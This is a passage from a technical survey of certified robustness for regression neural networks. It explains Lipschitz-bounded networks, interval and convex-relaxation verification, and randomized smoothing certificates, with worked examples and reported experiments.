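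A defence can mask the network's gradients, so using them in an attack is not always enough. If the defence changes the input before the network receives it, the attack also has to account for that change.

Nguyen and Raff did attack their defended networks directly, but with a fairly weak version of PGD. It started from the unaltered input and followed the gradient of the squared error, so it could miss the more damaging direction. An attack that tried both directions from several random starts would be a fairer test. It would need little computation on networks this small, but much more on large forecasting models. *INTARG* (2026), a study of attacks on time-series forecasts, notes that defences in that field often trade off robustness against accuracy and computing time.

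## Proven bounds on how far the output can move

A network that survives every known attack may still fail against a better one. A certificate rules this out within a stated limit. For a regression network f and an input x, a certificate of radius R is a proof that

|f(x + δ) − f(x)| ≤ τ for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ R

For a given input, a successful attack gives an upper bound on the size of the smallest perturbation that moves the prediction by more than τ, and a certificate gives a lower bound. For example, if an attack of size 0.5 succeeds and the certified radius is 0.15, the smallest such perturbation has a size between 0.15 and 0.5. A failed attack at 0.3 doesn't narrow this range, because a different perturbation of that size might succeed.

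Brau and colleagues point out that being robust and being certifiable are independent. A network may withstand every small perturbation even though nobody has a practical way to prove it. A linear model with a slope of 100 is trivial to certify, but its input can move by only 0.002 if its output must stay within a tolerance of 0.2.

### Networks with a fixed Lipschitz constant

A network with a known Lipschitz constant L has a certified radius of τ/L, meaning that no input perturbation within that radius can move the output by more than τ. The usual estimates of L for deep networks are far too large to be useful, so some designers choose L first and build the network to satisfy it.

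The most common design gives every layer a constant of at most 1, so that no layer lengthens a change. Multiplying the final output by L then gives a network whose constant is at most L. Brau and colleagues describe three ways to keep the layers within the limit during training:

- **A penalty** pulls each weight matrix towards an orthogonal one, which preserves the length of every vector. The penalty competes with the training error, so the matrices end up only close to orthogonal.
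- **A formula** converts freely trained numbers θ into a matrix that always obeys the limit. One such formula is the matrix exponential exp(θ − θᵀ). With two inputs it produces a rotation, which turns a vector without stretching it.
- **A special training algorithm** starts from orthogonal matrices and takes only steps that keep them orthogonal.

A classifier's certified radius at an input depends on the gap between its two highest scores, so computing it takes one run of the network. A regression network with a fixed tolerance τ and Lipschitz bound L has the same radius, τ/L, at every input, and its designer knows that radius before training starts.

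The limit makes the model less accurate wherever the true function is steeper than L. Suppose house prices jump by £40,000 within 100 metres at the edge of a school's catchment area. A model limited to £30,000 per kilometre can change its valuation by only £3,000 over that distance, so it must misvalue a house on one side by at least £18,500. Shumitskaya and colleagues report that such constraints often make image-quality scores agree less well with human judgements.

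The design can also restrict a network more than the limit requires. As an earlier section explained, ReLU layers with a constant of 1 cannot represent |x| exactly. Designers can avoid this with an activation that sorts small groups of numbers, or with residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. Brau and colleagues cite a proof that residual ReLU networks with a constant of 1 can approximate any single-output function with that constant. They know of no such proof for functions with several outputs.

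A correct theorem can still yield a wrong certificate if the software that computes it has a flaw. The standard way to compute a layer's largest singular value approaches it from below, so stopping the computation early makes L too small and the radius too large. Brau and colleagues describe a study that found exploitable errors in a published certifier for classifiers. The program certified 98.42 per cent of a set of handwritten digits at a radius of 1.58, yet attacks within that radius succeeded on more digits than would be possible if the certificates were correct.

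### Passing intervals through a network

A verifier takes an ordinary trained network and works out which outputs are possible when the input lies in a given range. The simplest method, interval bound propagation, replaces every number in the calculation with a lower and an upper limit. Take the network

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

at the input (0.5, 0.4), where the output is 1.0, and let the attacker change each input by up to 0.1.

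1. The inputs lie in [0.4, 0.6] and [0.3, 0.5].
2. Their sum lies in [0.7, 1.1] and their difference in [−0.1, 0.3].
3. ReLU leaves the first interval unchanged and cuts the other to [0, 0.3].
4. Adding the limits gives an output between 0.7 and 1.4.

The true range is 0.8 to 1.2. Interval propagation overstates it because it treats the two neurons as independent. The output can reach 1.4 only if x₂ is 0.5 in one neuron and 0.3 in the other.

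Convex relaxation keeps track of how each neuron depends on the inputs. The first neuron is always on, so its output is exactly x₁ + x₂. The other may be on or off, so the verifier encloses its output between two straight lines. If z is the difference x₁ − x₂, ReLU(z) is never below z and, on this interval, never above 0.75(z + 0.1). Substituting these lines gives

2x₁ ≤ f ≤ 1.75x₁ + 0.25x₂ + 0.075

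and therefore an output between 0.8 and 1.25. With a tolerance of 0.3, convex relaxation certifies this input and interval propagation does not.

With a tolerance of 0.22, the network is still safe, but proving it requires splitting the problem into two cases. If the uncertain neuron is on, the output is 2x₁, which is at most 1.2. If it is off, the output is x₁ + x₂, which is at most 1.1. This gives the exact maximum, but every uncertain neuron can double the number of cases, so 100 of them can produce up to about 10³⁰ cases. Brau and colleagues note that complete verification of ReLU networks, which always reaches the right answer, is NP-complete.

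*Position*, a critique of certified defences by Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), explains that even the faster methods are impractical for complex networks or very large inputs, because passing bounds through every layer takes too much time and memory. Each layer also widens the bounds, so developers usually have to train the network with an extra term that rewards tight ones. Verifiers are therefore much better suited to a small network that predicts house prices from 13 features than to a weather model with millions of inputs.

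### Adding noise to the input

Randomized smoothing needs neither the network's weights nor a special design. It runs the network on many noisy copies of the input, x + e, and combines the predictions. Each number in e comes from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The simplest combination is the average:

g(x) = E[f(x + e)]

Averaging the output over noisy copies of the input flattens its steep parts. With σ = 0.1, at most about 4 per cent of the copies land on the earlier ramp, so the maximum slope there falls from 100 to about 4.

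Smoothing gives a guarantee for any network because a small shift of the input barely changes the distribution of its noisy copies. Let p be the probability that a noisy prediction has some property, such as lying within the tolerance, let Φ be the standard normal cumulative distribution function, and let σ be the standard deviation of the Gaussian noise. Moving the input by δ changes Φ⁻¹(p) by at most ‖δ‖/σ. Suppose 99 per cent of the noisy predictions are acceptable and σ is 0.5. A perturbation of length 0.25 can lower Φ⁻¹(p) from 2.33 to no less than 1.83, so at least 96.6 per cent remain acceptable.

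Miri Rekavandi, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2024) turned this fact into a certificate for regression in *RS-Reg*. The user chooses an accepted range of outputs and a required probability P. If a noisy prediction at x falls in the range with probability p, then a noisy prediction at any input within

R = σ(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(P))

falls in it with probability at least P. This certificate is about the original network given a single noisy copy of the input. If p is 0.99 and the user also requires 0.99, the radius is zero.

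### The mean, the trimmed mean and the median

Combining many noisy predictions can give a stronger guarantee, but one extreme prediction can greatly shift a plain average. If one of 1,000 predictions is a billion, it raises the average by a million. *RS-Reg* therefore assumes that the outputs have known limits when it certifies the average.

Miri Rekavandi, Farokhi and colleagues removed this assumption in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized α-Smoothing for Regression Models* (2024). Their trimmed mean sorts the n noisy predictions, discards a fraction α from each end and averages the rest. With α = 0 it is the ordinary mean, and as α approaches one half it becomes the median.

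The guarantee holds if no more than αn predictions are unacceptable, because trimming then removes them all, even if they are all too high. The remaining predictions lie in the accepted range, so their average does too. Suppose each of 50 noisy predictions is acceptable with probability 0.9. Without trimming, the guarantee requires all 50 to be acceptable, which has a probability of only 0.005. Trimming 15 per cent from each end raises the probability of a guaranteed acceptable result to 0.94, and trimming 20 per cent raises it to 0.99.

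Taking the trimmed mean of 50 predictions also enlarges the certified radius. The trimmed mean is acceptable with probability at least 0.99 as long as each prediction is acceptable with probability at least 0.9. If each prediction is acceptable with probability 0.99 at the unaltered input and σ is 0.5, the radius is 0.5 × (2.33 − 1.28) = 0.52, compared with zero for a single noisy prediction.

Median smoothing, which Chiang and colleagues introduced in 2020 for object detection, gives a range instead of a probability. Shumitskaya and colleagues state that, for any perturbation of length up to ε, the median stays between the Φ(−ε/σ) and Φ(ε/σ) percentiles of the predictions on noisy copies of the original input. With ε = 0.25 and σ = 0.5, these are the 31st and 69th percentiles. If the predictions are house valuations that follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of £20,000,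 an attack within this limit can move the median by at most £10,000. Extreme outputs affect the range only if they are common enough to shift those percentiles.

| Prediction | Guarantee under attack | Model it applies to |
|---|---|---|
| One noisy prediction | Acceptable with probability P | The original network with noise added |
| Trimmed mean | Acceptable with probability P | The trimmed mean of n noisy predictions |
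| Median | Stays between two percentiles | The exact median over all possible noise |
| Mean, with the variance certificate below | Moves by at most τ | The exact mean over all possible noise |

A program can only estimate the exact mean or median from a finite number of noisy copies, so in practice those two certificates also hold only with a stated level of confidence.

### Finding a camera's position

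Miri Rekavandi and colleagues tested trimmed smoothing on a network that predicts a camera's position from a photograph. They used three outdoor scenes in Cambridge and accepted errors of up to 1 metre in one and 5 metres in the others. For each photograph, they used 100 noisy copies to estimate how often the predictions were acceptable, and took a trimmed mean of 10 predictions as the final prediction.

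Smoothing lowered the median certified error at every perturbation size tested. Certified error adds 1.5 metres to the error of any photograph whose certified radius is too small to cover the perturbation. Photographs with poor lighting or a blocked view often had no certificate. The estimates used a confidence level of 75 per cent, so up to one in four could be too optimistic, which is a weak standard for a self-driving car.

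The radii are in the ℓ2 norm. For d inputs, the matching ℓ∞ radius is smaller by a factor of √d, and for these colour photographs d is about 1.2 million. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an ℓ2 radius of 0.1 guarantees safety against changes to all pixel values only up to 0.00009 each, about one fortieth of a single brightness step.

### A certificate from the variance

The probability certificates record only whether each noisy prediction is acceptable. Zhang and Frank also use how widely the predictions vary. If C is the variance of f(x + e), the mean g moves by at most τ within the radius

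R = σ √ln(1 + τ²/C)

The formula follows in four steps from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a shorter route than the one in the paper:

1. Moving the input by δ has the same effect on the average as reweighting the noisy copies of x. A copy with noise e gets the weight w = exp(δ·e/σ² − ‖δ‖²/2σ²), which is how likely that copy is after the move divided by how likely it was before.
2. The weights average 1, so g(x + δ) − g(x) is the average of (f(x + e) − g(x))(w − 1).
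3. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this average cannot exceed the product of the two factors' standard deviations. The first is √C, and for normal noise the other is √(exp(‖δ‖²/σ²) − 1).
4. Setting √C · √(exp(R²/σ²) − 1) equal to τ and solving for R gives the formula.

With σ = 0.5, C = 0.04 and τ = 0.2, τ²/C is 1 and the radius is 0.5 × √ln 2 = 0.416. If the variance C were 0.01, the radius would be 0.634.

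Zhang and Frank derive the formula by finding the function whose average moves furthest for a given variance. That function reaches the bound exactly, so nobody can prove a larger radius from the variance alone.

### Using the slope of the smoothed model

The variance does not show how much of the variation comes from a steady slope and how much from bumps. Let G be the length of the gradient of g at x. The predictions then split into a linear part, with variance σ²G², and a remainder, with variance C − σ²G². A perturbation of length R moves the average of the linear part by at most RG. Applying the same inequality to the remainder gives the largest possible total movement:

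RG + √(C − σ²G²) · √(exp(R²/σ²) − 1 − R²/σ²)

The certified radius is the R at which this total equals τ. The table again uses σ = 0.5, C = 0.04 and τ = 0.2.

| Gradient length G | Certified radius |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.535 |
| 0.2 | 0.444 |
| 0.333 | 0.416 |
| 0.4 | 0.500 |

G cannot be above 0.4 here, because the linear part would then vary more than the whole function. At 0.4 the function is exactly linear and the radius is τ/G. The lowest radius, at G = 0.333, equals the radius derived from the variance alone, because that radius must hold for the worst possible slope. Knowing G exactly can therefore enlarge the radius but never reduce it.

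In practice, a program has to estimate both quantities:

1. Run the network on several thousand noisy copies of the input.
2. Estimate C and take the upper end of its confidence interval.
3. Estimate G by averaging f(x + e)e/σ², which equals the gradient of g on average, and calculate a confidence interval for its length.
4. Use the value of G in that interval that gives the smallest radius.

None of these steps needs the network's gradients, so the method works on a black-box model. Zhang and Frank's strongest version also uses the average prediction and the known limits of the output. This version has no simple formula for the radius, so a program computes it numerically.

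### Rotated digits and faces

Zhang and Frank first tested the gradient certificate on three simple functions of two inputs, where they could calculate the true safe radius numerically. The certificate gave larger average radii than trimmed smoothing at both tolerances on all three functions, and none of its radii exceeded the true radius.

They then tested a network that predicts how far a handwritten digit has been rotated, with a tolerance of 10 degrees, and one that predicts a person's age from a photograph, with a tolerance of 6 years. Each test used 100 images. The table shows the average ℓ2 radius at each method's best noise level.

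| Certificate | Digit rotation | Age |
|---|---|---|
| Trimmed smoothing | 0.120 | 0.817 |
| Mean, variance and output limits | 0.090 | 1.651 |
| The same with the gradient | 0.210 | 2.152 |

On the digits, the new certificate did better than trimmed smoothing when it used the gradient and worse when it didn't. With the gradient, it certified every digit and gave a larger radius than trimmed smoothing on 94 of them. Trimmed smoothing failed to certify six digits at its best noise level of 0.06, and all of them at noise levels of 0.5 or more, probably because too few noisy predictions stayed within 10 degrees. On the faces, trimmed smoothing failed to certify 59 of 100.

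The comparison isn't entirely like for like. Both methods used a setting of 0.9, but for trimmed smoothing this is the probability that a prediction under attack is acceptable, while for the new certificates it is the confidence in the estimates of C and G. The two methods also certify different predictions. In addition, Zhang and Frank chose each method's noise level on the same images they used for the comparison.

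The radii are still small. A radius of 0.210, spread evenly over the 784 pixels of a digit, changes each pixel by 0.0075, or about two brightness steps. For the faces, a radius of 2.152 changes each pixel by about five steps.

Accuracy matters as well, because heavy noise can produce a large radius by making the network's output barely depend on its input. The digits do not seem to have this problem. At a noise level of 0.75, 95 per cent of them had both a prediction within 10 degrees of the truth and a radius of at least 0.15, compared with 39 per cent for trimmed smoothing. But the large radii for the faces may partly reflect age estimates that hardly depend on the face, because noise of 0.75 on pixels that run from 0 to 1 hides most of a photograph.

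The age radii are probably smaller than necessary because the assumed output range includes negative ages. The certificate assumes outputs between −M and M, and Zhang and Frank set M to 116 for ages between 0 and 116. Subtracting 58 from every prediction would halve M, and a smaller M can only enlarge the radius.

### How close the certificates come to real attacks

To see how conservative the certificates are, Zhang and Frank attacked the smoothed digit model with PGD at a noise level of 0.5. On 82 digits, the smallest successful attack was on average 3.4 times as large as the certified radius (average attack length 0.504, average radius 0.146). They left out the other 18 digits because no attack of length up to 5 succeeded on them, so the average gap over all 100 is larger.

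The true safe distance lies between the lower bound given by the certificate and the upper bound given by the attack. A better attack might reduce the upper bound, and a certificate that used more information about the network might raise the lower bound.

On two digits, an attack succeeded inside the certified radius. Zhang and Frank attribute both failures to estimation error, and two failures in 100 fit their confidence level of 95 per cent. In the worse case, though, the attack succeeded at only 39 per cent of the certified radius.

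The confidence level is approximate because the intervals for C and G assume that the estimates follow a normal distribution, which is true only in the limit of very many samples. Trimmed smoothing does not need this assumption, because it counts acceptable predictions and an exact formula gives the confidence bound for a count. When Zhang and Frank checked their method on one digit, the radius was within 10 per cent of its large-sample value with 5,000 noisy copies and within 5 per cent with 10,000.

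Good results on one digit do not rule out problems elsewhere. Suppose a network returns 1,000 on one noisy copy in 100,000 and zero on the rest. The true variance is about 10, but a sample of 10,000 copies will miss the large value 90 per cent of the time, giving an estimated variance of zero. Known limits on the output reduce such errors, which is another reason to prefer the bounded version.

### When noise hides what the network measures

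Shumitskaya and colleagues measured how much accuracy image-quality networks lose when noise hides the flaws they are meant to detect. They compared several methods on three networks that score a picture without comparing it to an original. The table shows the average rank correlation with human scores, where 1 is perfect agreement, and the time it took to score and certify one picture from 2,000 noisy samples.

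| Method | Noise 0.1 | Noise 0.25 | Noise 0.5 | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, trimmed mean or median | 0.66 | 0.38 | −0.04 | 4.2 s |
| Median after removing noise | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 7.9 s |
| Noise added to features | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 6.9 s |

The mean, trimmed mean and median gave the same results to two decimal places, which suggests that outliers are rare in these networks. The choice between them mattered far less than the amount of noise. At a noise level of 0.5, the scores were no longer related to human judgements, so a certificate for them would be useless.

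The last row shows the method by Shumitskaya and colleagues described earlier. It extracts the features only once, so it takes 33 milliseconds per picture without the certificate. Part of its advantage in the table comes from how the methods were compared, since noise of 0.5 in the features is not the same as noise of 0.5 in the pixels. Shumitskaya and colleagues also trained the part of the network that turns noisy features into a score, while the methods in the first row used the networks unchanged.

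In this method, median smoothing gives a proven bound on how far the score can move when the features change by a given amount. To convert this into a change in the picture, Shumitskaya and colleagues divide the feature noise level by the norm of the Jacobian at that picture. The resulting radius is only an estimate, because the conversion assumes that the slopes stay the same nearby. The ramp example shows how badly that assumption can fail just before a steep section. The method issues no certificate when the Jacobian norm is below 0.001, which happened in 1.5 per cent of cases, but a slightly larger norm can be just as misleading. A proven radius would need an upper limit on the slopes throughout the neighbourhood.

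### Smoothing without a certificate

Smoothing can also serve as an ordinary defence. In *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction*, Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026) applied it to networks that use a car's recent positions to predict where it will go. The attacker drives that car slightly differently from normal to mislead a self-driving vehicle, using only movements that a real car could make.

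The experiments used two networks, Trajectron++ and ADAPT, on left turns from a driving simulator and on recordings of German roundabouts. Each smoothed prediction averaged the network's predictions for 20 noisy copies of the input. The table gives the average distance in metres between the predicted and true paths, first without an attack and then with an attack of up to 1 metre. For each network, it uses the type of noise that helped on both datasets without retraining. This was noise in the recorded positions for Trajectron++ and in the car's control inputs, such as acceleration, for ADAPT.

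| Network and data | Original: clean / attacked | Smoothed: clean / attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++, left turns | 0.47 / 2.06 | 0.47 / 2.02 |
| Trajectron++, roundabouts | 0.12 / 6.34 | 0.34 / 2.71 |
| ADAPT, left turns | 1.17 / 2.95 | 1.16 / 1.43 |
| ADAPT, roundabouts | 0.54 / 0.75 | 0.49 / 0.57 |

Smoothing more than halved the error under attack in two cases but barely changed it for Trajectron++ on left turns. Schumann and colleagues conclude that smoothing reduces accuracy marginally at most, but the error of Trajectron++ on roundabouts without an attack nearly tripled. Retraining that network with noisy controls lowered its error under attack further, to 1.10 metres, with an error of 0.38 metres without an attack.

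Other settings made the predictions worse. Strong noise in the controls raised Trajectron++'s error on roundabouts from 4.99 to 10.60 metres under the weakest attack. Strong noise in the positions raised ADAPT's clean error on left turns from 1.17 to 6.58 metres. A developer would have to choose the setting before knowing which one works.

Schumann and colleagues did not calculate certificates, so these results show only how smoothing performed against one kind of attack. An attacker who knew about the smoothing could design the movement to increase the error in the average of the noisy predictions, and might do more damage.

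### Stable, but perhaps wrong

Cullen and colleagues argue that certificates may give users a false sense of security. Their critique concerns classifiers, but its main points also apply to regression. A certified prediction can still be wrong. For example, a model that predicts the same value for every house has an unlimited certified radius.

A certificate also does not show whether someone has already altered the input. The program calculates the radius around whatever input it receives, so an altered input can get a certificate as easily as an unaltered one. Cullen and colleagues add that an attacker who can see the certificates learns where not to look for damaging inputs, and they recommend showing certificates only to trusted users.

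The guarantee still helps when an attacker may have altered the input. If the attacker moved it by no more than R, the original input lies within R of the one the model received, so the prediction for the original is within τ of the prediction the user sees. The user needs to know only that no attacker could have moved the input further than R, not whether an attack took place.

Developers can assess correctness by measuring accuracy separately. If the true value stays fixed and the clean error is at most c, the error under attack is at most c + τ. Zhang and Frank's figure of 95 per cent for the digits counts only predictions that are both accurate and certified. It measures the model's average performance on test images, so it cannot establish that the prediction for a new image is correct.

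The restriction to a stated threat is harder to overcome. A certificate for small pixel changes does not cover fog, a printed patch or a slightly turned camera. Researchers can sometimes choose a limit that matches the real threat better. Brau and colleagues describe certificates for text in which the limit is a number of edits instead of a distance. For a table of housing data, an interval verifier can let the reported distance to the station vary by 1 km while keeping the number of bedrooms fixed. Someone still has to decide in advance what an attacker can change, and the proof does not help if that decision is wrong.

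Sometimes the stated threat is so large that no accurate model could be certified against it. Suppose a surveyor wants a certificate that misreporting the distance by 1 km never changes a valuation by more than £25,000. In the earlier example, the true values of two houses whose distances differ by 1 km are £30,000 apart. Any model with this certificate must therefore misvalue at least one of them by £2,500 or more, even when both distances are reported correctly.
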